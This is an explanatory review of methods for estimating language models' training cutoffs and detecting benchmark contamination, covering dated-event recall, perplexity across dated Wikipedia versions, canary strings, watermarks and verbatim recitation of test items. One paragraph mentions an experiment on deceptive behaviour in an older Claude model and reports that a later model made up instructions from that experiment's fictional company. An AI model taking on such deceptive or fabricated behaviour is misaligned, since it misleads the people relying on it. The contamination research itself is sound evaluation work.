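The average score alone cannot establish this, because guesses and grading mistakes also earn points. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the benchmark dates from January 2024 but averaged 0.32 on questions about September 2025. PLLuM got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. One of Pęzik and colleagues' example questions asks when the boxer George Foreman died, and the grader could give a high score to the answer that he was still alive in 2025. An auditor therefore has to read the full-mark answers to questions about late events.

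The auditor also has to consider how many questions the model attempted. The chance of guessing an exact date within a known year is about 1 in 365. Across 300 such questions, a model guessing at random would get about 0.8 right on average, so one correct date in a large test proves little. Several correct dates from the same month, or a correct but unexpected name, are much stronger evidence.

### Event recall in models trained on historical text

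Researchers can check this reasoning on models whose training texts they chose by date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines covering 1700 to 2025. They measured how surprising each event was to the model and also tested the model's knowledge of the event and its date.

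For the recall test, they removed descriptions that contained a year and kept 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, could identify and date correctly. The same modern model graded the answers. Under the strict criterion, an answer had to give the correct year and some correct information beyond the description in the question. The relaxed criterion did not require the year. The results for four models were:

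| Model | Intended cutoff | Recall before cutoff, strict / relaxed | Recall after cutoff, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on self-generated instructions | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

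TypewriterLM failed the strict test on almost 94% of the events before its cutoff. Some of those events may have been missing from its training texts, but wrong answers are weak evidence that an event came after the cutoff. TimeCapsuleLLM got no strict answers right in either period, so its score of zero after 1875 can't show whether later text leaked into its training data.

Recall also depends on how a model has learned to answer questions. The base version of Talkie-1930 recalled 2.9% of the earlier events under the strict criterion, compared with 34.5% after instruction tuning. Tuning may have added some knowledge, but the gain is so large that tuning probably also made the model better at answering questions about what it had already learned.

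TypewriterLM's few correct answers about events after 1913 led Luo and colleagues to errors in its training data. The model correctly answered questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both answers to volumes of long-running publications that the library catalogue had dated by the first year of the series. Some of the text was therefore much newer than 1913, although nearly all of the collection was older.

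The test can also miss such leaks. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie-1930 had correctly identified who was US president in 1936, six years after its intended cutoff. But under their strict criterion, it recalled none of the 1,025 events after 1930.

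## Which version of a changing text does a model know best?

Wikipedia editors may revise an article hundreds of times, and a model's training data can contain several versions from different years. Cheng and colleagues introduced the effective cutoff in March 2024. They find it by measuring the model's perplexity on each dated version and looking for the lowest value.

### How the method works

Cheng and colleagues built two test sets. The first, for text that people keep revising, contains 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, each in 85 monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. The second, for text that accumulates without changing, contains 500 New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. They took the news articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which later removed the newspaper's articles because of copyright concerns.

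They calculated perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each Wikipedia version and the first 256 tokens of each news article. Some values were extreme, for example when an article became a redirect page for a month. The researchers therefore dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

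The effective cutoff is the month with a relative perplexity of 0. With invented averages for five months and two models, the calculation looks like this:

| Version | Model A, perplexity | Model B, perplexity | Relative perplexity, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10.4 | 10.04 | 0.8 |
| February | 10.1 | 10.01 | 0.5 |
| March | 9.6 | 9.96 | 0 |
| April | 9.9 | 9.99 | 0.3 |
| May | 10.6 | 10.06 | 1 |

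Both models have an effective cutoff of March, but Model A's perplexity is 9% lower for March than for May, while Model B's is only 1% lower. The rescaled values hide this difference. Because Model B's minimum is so shallow, a small disturbance could easily move it to another month. Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a spread of likely dates, since the minimum is not always sharp.

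In the researchers' own tests, the minimum was fairly stable. It fell in the same place for Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion parameters, and for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion, although the smaller models had more uneven curves. The dates were also stable when they used only 100 articles, but became less consistent with 50.

### Matches and mismatches

The method worked best on models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets. The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its creators deliberately repeated three times. Perplexity dropped noticeably for that month's versions in all three families of Pile models. Other models matched much older versions than their newest copy of Wikipedia:

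| Models | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Version with the lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| OLMo | Early 2023 | Early 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| Falcon-RW | None; wikipedia.org excluded | Around January 2020 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff is almost four years earlier than the date of its Wikipedia copy. Cheng and colleagues also tested three models with undisclosed training data, so they could not check the effective cutoffs they found against the data. Mistral and Llama 2 also had early effective cutoffs, while Gemma's was around 2021.

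### Old pages in new crawls

To explain the mismatches, Cheng and colleagues searched almost four trillion tokens of public training data for copies of their test articles. For each article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and compared them with every monthly version of that article. If a document differed from its closest version by less than 20% of its length, they counted it as a copy from that month.

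More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data matched versions from before 2023. The most common versions dated from around mid-2019, and the model's perplexity was also lowest on versions from that time.

Much of the old text came from Common Crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) describes Common Crawl's archives as monthly collections of about two to three billion web addresses each. If a website copied a Wikipedia article in 2016 and never updated it, a 2023 archive can still contain the 2016 text. So a developer who adds recent archives to make a model more current also adds old text.

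The other cause is incomplete deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data. In Falcon-RW's data, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their citation numbers. RedPajama's data contained ten copies of the article on Adam Sandler. Each extra copy gives the model more training on that version, which tends to lower the model's perplexity on it.

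The result also depends on which duplicate a developer keeps. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure that keeps the most recently crawled page when two pages are nearly identical. The procedure removed more than 80% of the pages crawled around 2020. Keeping the older page, or choosing at random, would leave more old text in the data.

Deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. Pythia's developers trained a second set of models on a deduplicated version of the Pile, which did not deliberately repeat the March 2020 Wikipedia. The sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, towards the dates of the older copies from Common Crawl. Since the two sets of models differ mainly in the repeated text, the shift is good evidence that the number of copies of each version affects the effective cutoff.

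### Errors of three to five years

The method did no better when van Adrichem and colleagues applied it to five more recent base models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. Its dates were 37 to 63 months too early, whereas the verb-tense estimate was off by no more than a year. Llama 3.2-1B matched Wikipedia versions from November 2020, while the larger Llama 3.2-3B matched versions from May 2019.

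Part of the gap arises because one date is for Wikipedia and the other, December 2023, is the end of all the training data. The original test set also stops in April 2023, so a test over the same period would give a date at least eight months too early for these models. That still leaves more than two years unexplained for each model, and about four and a half for OLMo 2.

Old web copies could account for much of OLMo 2's error. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), web pages make up 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in its main pretraining collection. Direct copies of Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute only 3.7 billion, or less than 0.1%. Researchers could test this explanation by counting the versions of each article in OLMo 2's public data, as Cheng and colleagues did for RedPajama.

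Llama 3 is harder to explain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that Meta kept only the most recent version of the page at each web address. An old Wikipedia copy on another site has a different address and would survive that step. But Meta also removed near-duplicates across the whole dataset, which should have eliminated many of them. The dates for the two Llama 3.2 models also differ by 18 months, even though model size had little effect on the date in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The minimum for these two models may be too shallow to give a reliable date.

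The articles may also become harder to predict. If editors add names and figures to an opening paragraph, perplexity can rise even in a model trained equally on every version. Rescaling each model's results does not correct for this. A second model with a much later cutoff could serve as a comparison, as with dated questions.

### Stale knowledge and newer facts

Other tests suggest that the early dates at least partly reflect what models know best. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. Fine-tuning the model on answers from a recent year improved its score for 2022 by up to 62%. The fine-tuning and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the improvement probably came mainly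 from knowledge the model already had.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often models favor an older fact over a newer one they also know. For 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of government or chief executive, they compared the probabilities that four base models assigned to the old and new names. When the question gave no date, the models favored the old name in 53% to 54% of cases.

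The models may not have known the new name in many of these errors, so the researchers next considered only cases where the model gave the new name a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. In 10.3% of these cases, Llama 3.1-8B favored the old name without a date and the new name with one. Across the four models, a one-line date prefix recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of such conflicts.

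A date also helps newer models. In *ViAdminShift*, 14 models that knew about Vietnam's reform were asked about old addresses. When the questions had no date, the models gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a post-reform date to the questions raised this to as much as 100%.

An early effective cutoff can therefore correctly date the version a model knows best and still fall several years before the end of the model's training data, as with RedPajama. An auditor cannot use an early effective cutoff to rule out contamination.

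### News headlines

News is better for estimating when training data ends because most articles do not keep being revised for years after publication. The New York Times results support this, since perplexity began to rise when the web data ended. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides further support with a test of twelve models trained on web text with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

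The researchers trained each 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens. They selected the text by crawl date, so it includes pages written much earlier but none collected after the cutoff. They measured perplexity on headlines about publicly listed companies. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity stopped falling around that year and then rose steadily. The other models followed the same pattern.

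These models are easier to date than most commercial ones because their data has a strict end date and their developers added no newer text in post-training. Yan and colleagues also knew each cutoff before they looked at the curve. An auditor would have to find the turning point without knowing the cutoff, possibly for a model trained on little text from the months just before it.

### Lüshi-1840

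A model trained on historical text allows a more careful test of what a rise in perplexity means. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 Classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840. Liu tested it on the annals in the *Qingshi gao*, a history that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals describe events year by year from 1645 to 1911, so the test covers events on both sides of the cutoff within one work.

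Liu measured surprisal in bits per character, which, like perplexity, is higher when a model finds a text less predictable. To correct for differences in difficulty, Liu divided each result by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. Lüshi-1840's relative surprisal was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38. Other models showed smaller increases:

| Model | Training text | Relative surprisal after 1840, divided by the value up to 1820 |
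|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | Books selected as pre-1840 | 1.38 |
| Four modern models | General text with no historical cutoff | 0.99–1.01 |
| Lüshi-old | Liu's first, badly dated collection | 1.09 |
| GPT-2 model | Classical Chinese texts, including the *Qingshi gao* | 1.09 |
| SikuGPT2 | Modern Chinese, then an imperial collection first completed in 1782 | 1.20 |

The GPT-2 model was trained on the same history used in the test, but its surprisal was still relatively higher for later events than for earlier ones. SikuGPT2 had no known cutoff, but its curve also began to rise in the 1820s. So although Lüshi-1840's rise was the largest, a rise does not prove that a model's training data ended before the events.

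To separate the effect of later sources from other differences between models, Liu trained two smaller models, one on the pre-1840 collection and the other on the same collection plus 34.3 million characters of later court records and books. The added text enlarged the collection by only 2.7%, but the rise in relative surprisal was 1.33 without it and 1.16 with it. The two models differed little on events before 1820 but diverged from the 1820s, when the added records begin.

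Lüshi-1840's relative surprisal rises gradually rather than jumping at the 1840 cutoff. It was 0.88 for the 1770s, 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.20 for the 1840s. The court chronicles that dominate its later training material end in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856. The curve therefore reflects how well the training texts cover each decade, and the boundary appears closer to 1820 than 1840.

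A change of test text can also look like a cutoff. Lüshi-old's training data effectively ended in 1644, apart from scattered later material, and its surprisal jumped in that year. Liu had used a different history for events before 1644, and the change of book caused the jump, rather than the date of the events. On annals from the *Qingshi gao* covering 1616 to 1643, Lüshi-old's relative surprisal was 1.27, compared with 1.04 on the other history for the same years.

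Liu also tested whether the models could match people to their courtesy names, the additional names that educated people traditionally used. Given four choices, Lüshi-1840 was right for 82% of people who died before 1800 and 35% of people born in 1840 or later. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 73% to 66%. However, this test would not have revealed that later court records had been added to the smaller models' training data. Those records seldom mention courtesy names, so adding them made no difference to the models' accuracy for the later group.

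None of the tests detected the small amount of late text left in Lüshi-1840's training data. Liu found at least four books probably written after 1840, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. One test did detect the heavier contamination in Lüshi-old. Given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, Lüshi-old ranked the first character of the next reign name as the most likely continuation, while Lüshi-1840 ranked it 203rd. A leaked benchmark may likewise be too small a part of a training collection to affect a curve averaged over thousands of other texts.

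### Access to token probabilities

To measure perplexity, an auditor needs the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Anyone who can download and run the model can calculate these probabilities without seeing its training data. The full Wikipedia test covers 425,000 article versions and up to 218 million tokens, but a smaller test with 100 articles needs only about 4.4 million tokens.

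The method needs token probabilities, so a service that returns only generated text is not enough. Repeating a prompt many times may work for estimating the probability of a common verb, but it is impractical for a Wikipedia passage with hundreds of specific tokens, many of them unlikely. Even with the probabilities, an auditor who cannot inspect the training data may be unable to tell whether an early date comes from old copies of the text or from a minimum too shallow to trust.

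## What does it show when a model knows a canary string?

A canary string is a long random code that researchers put in a document so that AI developers can recognize the document and keep it out of training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced the practice in 2022. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, BIG-bench's creators meant the same string to appear in every task and in any discussion of the benchmark.

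Anyone can also use the string to check a model after training. If a developer leaves the documents in, the model may learn the string and repeat it when asked. A correct answer shows that at least one document containing the string was in the training data.

Many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings so that a single filter can catch them all. This makes a correct answer harder to interpret, because the model could have learned the string from any of these benchmarks. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that the use of canary strings has not spread, since four widely used tests, ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have none. But all four predate the BIG-bench paper, and some newer benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, do have one.

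### Why a correct string is not a guess

The random part is usually a globally unique identifier, a 128-bit number written as 32 hexadecimal digits. The standard format fixes six bits, which leaves 122 random ones and about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possible strings. A computer that had made a billion guesses per second since the universe began would have tried less than one ten-billionth of them. If a model gives the right string without web search or help from the prompt, it must have learned it in training.

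The string's creation date is therefore a lower bound on the training cutoff. The BIG-bench string was created in 2022 or earlier, so it doesn't help date a model released in 2026. A new benchmark needs a new string to give a later bound, even if it also includes the old one for filtering.

Some canary strings are less random. The one in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, consists of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six hexadecimal digits. The digits allow about 17 million combinations, so a model is very unlikely to guess the string exactly. But the benchmark also counts near matches, because a model may have memorized the string with a wrong or missing character. The first 22 of the 28 characters are predictable, so a model that knew the naming pattern and made up the digits would match at least 78% of the string. The threshold for a near match has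 to be well above that.

The AgentFairBench string appears both in a public repository and in every item of an unpublished part of the test. A model that reproduces it may have learned it from either. Reproducing the string is evidence that the private items leaked only if the developer never had access to the repository, which an outsider can rarely confirm. Using a different string for each part would avoid the problem.

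### Models that know a canary string

The forum post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that can reproduce the BIG-bench string, the last two from late 2025. It doesn't give the prompts used or the number of attempts.

A forum user published the prompts they used to get the BIG-bench canary string from Llama 3.1 405B. They asked what a canary string is, whether the model knew the BIG-bench one, and whether it could try to provide it. The model first answered that it had no specific knowledge of the string, then gave the correct one. The user had abandoned an earlier attempt through Meta's chat service because the service searched the web.

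Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, is a related case, but the evidence is the content of the documents rather than a canary string. Its system card reportedly says that Anthropic trained it on transcripts from an experiment on deceptive behavior in an older Claude model. The transcripts have their own canary string. Early versions of Opus 4.6 made up instructions from the fictional company in the experiment. One suggested explanation is that Opus 4.6 has the same base model as Claude Opus 4, which had already learned from the transcripts. If so, filtering the newer data could not have removed their influence.

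### Knowing the string and knowing the test

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that BIG-bench test items had got into GPT-4's training data despite the canary strings. Knowing the string doesn't show that the other models were trained on test items, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions that contain none. It is better evidence that the developer's canary filter failed or didn't exist than that the model saw test questions.

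Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it dropped documents containing either the BIG-bench string or a similar string from the Alignment Research Center. Opus 4.5 can still reproduce the BIG-bench string, so at least one such document probably got through. Anthropic found that unusual formatting had let some test documents past its filters. Something similar could have happened here, for example if a web page split the string across two lines.

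Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, has confirmed that the company does not filter on canary strings. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of the string is therefore unsurprising and does not show that Google's other filters failed.

### Filtering on the questions themselves

Google instead searches its training data for the text of benchmark questions. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this misses benchmarks Google did not think to exclude. It adds that the data could still contain a model's worked answers to test problems, or a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a question on hummingbirds.

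A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger because it removes text containing a test question whether or not a canary string is present, but said they would still have preferred to use both methods.

The reply is convincing about the ornithologists. They probably wouldn't add a canary string to their discussion, so a canary filter would miss it too. The objection about overlooked benchmarks is still valid, because a developer can't search for questions it doesn't have.

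Filtering by canary string or by matching text doesn't reliably catch a reworded question with no string attached. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic filtered on canary strings and also removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. It also removed any document in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a test. Reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, remained in the training data. Anthropic now suggests attaching canary strings to models' answers as well as to the tests.

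### When a model does not produce the string

If a model fails to produce a canary string, that is only weak evidence that the benchmark was missing from its training data. People who repost a test question rarely copy the string at the top of the file, so a model can learn the question without the string.

A model's first answer may also not show everything it learned in training, as happened with Llama 3.1 405B. The answer can even depend on capitalization. When the same user asked GPT-4o mini about "BIG-BENCH", it described a benchmark that doesn't exist, but it usually identified the real one when the user wrote "BIG-bench".

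The string may also have been too rare for the model to memorize. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) note in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* that a large model that goes through its training data once will not memorize a document word for word unless the document appears at least a few times. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) makes the general point that detection methods can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

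### Ranking the string against unused ones

A model may assign a slightly higher probability to a string after training on it, even if it can't reproduce the string. An auditor can detect this by comparing the string's probability with those of similar, unpublished strings. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) developed this approach to measure whether language models memorize secrets, such as credit card numbers, from their training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows when such a comparison can serve as proof.

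Suppose a benchmark's creator generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to publish with the test, and keeps the other 999 private. Later, an auditor measures a model's loss on each string and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and a low loss means that the model predicts the string well.

If the model never saw the published string, the chance that this string ranks first is at most 1 in 1,000, so a first place gives p = 0.001. More generally, with N candidates:

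probability of rank k or better without training on the string ≤ k / N

For any given model, at most k strings can rank in the top k, and the creator was equally likely to have drawn any of the N. Even if the model ranks one string far above the rest for no good reason, the chance that the creator drew that string is only 1 in N. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know what was in the training data or train a second model for comparison.

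The bound holds only if the creator drew the string uniformly at random and its publication did not influence other text in the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because so many other people have written about Harry Potter. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code is unlikely to influence other text in this way.

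But if people quote the string elsewhere, as they do with BIG-bench's, its ranking first no longer shows that the model saw the benchmark. Ranking strings also requires token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

### How many copies a model needs to see

Wei and colleagues tested this method on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They used strings that were already in BLOOM's public training data rather than planting new ones. These strings were hashes, which are random-looking codes that programs compute from files. The researchers compared the model's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same length.

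Detection was reliable for hashes that appeared at least 90 times. Longer strings needed fewer copies because their loss is averaged over more tokens and so varies less by chance. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after 12 appearances, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only after more than 100.

A benchmark with a canary string in each of several hundred files could exceed these numbers, but the numbers may not hold for current models. BLOOM trained on about 366 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the pretraining data for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. In smaller experiments, Wei and colleagues kept the number of marked documents at 256 and added more unmarked text. The signal weakened in a 70-million-parameter model but hardly changed in a 410-million-parameter one.

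Two of the 128-character hashes gave weak results despite appearing many times. Most of their appearances were in a single document, so they came up in fewer separate training steps.

### How the design of a canary changes the result

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found another possible reason for such weak results. They fine-tuned models on examples that contained four-digit codes, then ranked each correct code among all 10,000 possible ones.

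In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B learned to sort bank customers' questions by topic and to end each answer with a code. When the training questions included the code, the model learned to copy it. If the researchers removed the code from the question after training, the correct code typically ranked no better than about 4,350th, even after 64 appearances in training. When the training questions never included the code, the correct code typically ranked first after 16 appearances.

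A canary string that appears many times in one file may have the same problem, since the model can copy each later appearance from the first. Benchmark creators should therefore put the string once in each of many files.

Timing mattered too, as the next table shows for codes that appeared eight times each. Schwarzschild and colleagues report the results as exposure, which is log₂ N − log₂ rank, so each additional point halves the rank. The table converts their median exposures to ranks. The learning rate sets how much training adjusts the model's weights.

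| When the code appeared | Constant learning rate | Declining learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | about 780th | about 23rd |
| Middle fifth | about 23rd | about 35th |
| Last fifth | 1st | about 4,000th |

With a constant learning rate, later appearances left a stronger trace, probably because less training followed to weaken it. When the rate declined instead, the last appearances came when training was barely changing the weights.

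A canary's rank also depended on the other canaries in the training data. Codes that appeared four times typically ranked around 970th when every code appeared four times, but first when the codes appeared different numbers of times.

Because of these effects, a poor rank can't rule out training on the string. They don't make a false alarm more likely, because the k/N bound does not depend on how a model learns. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, so the effects may be larger or smaller in pretraining.

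### Marks in the wording of the questions

A developer could delete a canary string and still train on the questions, so some researchers put the mark in the wording of the questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), a language model rephrases each question with its output biased toward "green" tokens, a part of its vocabulary selected by a secret key. In one science question, the share of green tokens was 47% in an ordinary rephrasing and 73% in one with a strong watermark. A model trained on the marked questions becomes slightly more likely to produce green tokens, which an auditor with the key can measure. Detection is easier for larger benchmarks.

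*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method that rephrases a benchmark several times, each time with a different key. The creator publishes one version and keeps the others private. An auditor tests whether the model's perplexity is lower, on average, on the public version than on the private ones. The method detected contamination in a 1-billion-parameter model after further training on 6.7 billion tokens, even though each test set appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of the text.

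However, STAMP's false-alarm rate can be higher than intended. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) found that it reached 15.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, at a threshold meant to allow 5%. STAMP assumes that the two versions of a test are equally predictable, on average, for a model that has seen neither. But a single key affects the wording of every public question, so if that key happens to favor common words, the whole public version will be easier to predict.

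Ranking the public version against the private ones would restore the k/N guarantee if the creator chose the public version at random. But with 19 private versions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. Reaching 0.001 would require 999 private rephrasings of the whole benchmark, whereas extra random strings are easy to generate.

Invisible marks avoid this problem because they leave the wording unchanged. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) draws one such mark at random and ranks it against unused marks in the same text. Wei and colleagues similarly replaced some letters with lookalike characters. They found that these marks weaken one another when several data owners use the method, and warn that a developer can remove them.

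## What does it show when a model recites test questions?

A model that writes out a test question word for word has probably seen it in training, unless the prompt gave the wording away. Early tests did not fully rule this out. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first part of a test item and the name of its dataset, then asked for the rest. They call this prompt a guided instruction.

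The researchers tested ten items from each of two portions of seven datasets. In their best method, GPT-4 compares the completions with the originals, and a portion counts as contaminated if there is one exact match or two near-exact ones. These verdicts agreed with those of human experts 92% to 100% of the time. But the experts judged the completions too, so the agreement shows that GPT-4 grades well but doesn't show that the training data contained the items. As a better check, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, and the method then found at least one exact copy from each.

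The weakness is that the prompt already contains part of the answer. One of Golchin and Surdeanu's examples comes from WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. The first half of the item describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." The prompt also specified that the missing sentence follows from the first half, and GPT-4 produced the exact wording, "The cat waited at the top." But WNLI items usually repeat a clause with a noun in place of the pronoun, so anyone who knows the format could write the same sentence.

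As a control, Golchin and Surdeanu left out the dataset's name, WNLI, and GPT-4 wrote a different sentence. They argue that only contamination can explain the difference. But the name may just have led the model to use WNLI's usual format.

### Continuing past the answer

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, avoids this problem by looking only for test items that are not in the prompt. The researchers gave base models three to eight solved examples and one test question. They switched off the signals that normally end an answer, so each model kept writing until it reached a length limit. They then compared the extra text with the test's other items.

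An item counts as leaked only if the model writes the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase or a renamed variable rules out a match. For a programming problem, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program doesn't count.

The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of items that each model recited in full on eight of them:

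| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ (same problems, more tests) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
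| MMLU (general knowledge) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

ERNIE often recited items in the order they appear in the test. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it wrote out the next 15, and 14 of them matched completely. After a GSM8K question, it wrote the next questions with their worked solutions. This suggests that the training data contained copies of whole test files, rather than a few questions quoted on a forum. It does not show that anyone put them there on purpose, because the files are available online and a web crawler could have collected them.

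Baidu, the Chinese company that develops ERNIE, released the model on November 5, 2026. According to a Chinese news report on the launch, 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), Baidu compared the model with the same three rivals and claimed the best results for a model of its size. Baidu does not appear to have replied publicly to the contamination findings.

### Matches without contamination

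The WinoGrande results are similar for all four models, including the two that recited little else. WinoGrande consists largely of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model must say who gets the easier cases in one sentence and the harder cases in the other. A model that sees one sentence can write its twin without having seen it before, and the solved examples in the prompt include such a pair. The researchers therefore do not treat these matches as evidence of contamination.

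The reading test DROP may have the same problem. It has several questions about each passage, and the prompt includes the passage for the current question. A model could copy the passage, add an obvious question such as who scored first, and answer it correctly. All four models recited between 1.9% and 3.3% of DROP, which fits this explanation at least as well as contamination. Similar rates across unrelated models are a warning sign of such guessing, although they can also arise when all the models trained on the same web pages.

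### What recitation misses

The strict rule can leave out most of the questions a model recites. On HumanEval+, ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the questions in full, but only 6.1% together with the reference solution. HumanEval+ takes its questions from HumanEval, but the reference solutions can differ, so a model that had memorized the HumanEval solution would usually fail to match the HumanEval+ one. Similarly, ERNIE reproduced 2% of the MATH-500 questions, but none with the exact reference answer.

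The percentages for GPQA and MMLU are not comparable because the researchers let models write up to 4,096 tokens on GPQA but only 256 on MMLU, which is enough for just a few short questions. With a longer limit, models might have recited more of MMLU.

As with canary strings, a model may have learned from a test question without being able to recite it, for example if it saw the question only once or in another language. The researchers therefore warn that finding no recited questions does not establish that the training data was clean. Tests based on token probabilities are designed to detect these weaker traces, but their evidence is less direct than a recited question.

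### Scores without the recited items

The researchers also calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every recited item wrong and keeps the total number of items the same. They took the original scores from separate runs in which the models stopped normally. The averages over the 20 benchmarks were:

| Model | Original average | Adjusted average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.62 |
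| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 4.98 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.47 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. It also lowers scores for the WinoGrande matches, even though the researchers do not regard those matches as evidence. The WinoGrande matches account for more than a third of the small drops in Hy3's and DeepSeek's scores.

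For a heavily contaminated test, the adjustment is far too severe because it assumes the model could not have solved any recited item without having memorized it. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score falls from 98.60 to 14.20. DeepSeek scored 95.80 on the same test without reciting any items, so a comparable model can evidently answer nearly all the questions.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the items, which leaves 19.9%. Its adjusted score of 17.21 comes entirely from those remaining items, so it answered 17.21/19.9 of them correctly, or about 86%. The same calculation for three tests gives:

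| Benchmark | ERNIE's score on recited items | ERNIE's score on other items | Other three models' scores on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 88–96% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86% | 72–85% |
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% | 48–51% |

GPQA provides the best evidence that contamination raised a score. ERNIE scored much higher on the questions it had recited than on the others, where it did no better than the other models. The recited questions may have been easier, and the other models' scores on them would show whether they were. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE scored almost the same on both groups, either because it could answer the questions without having seen them or because it had also seen the ones it did not recite.

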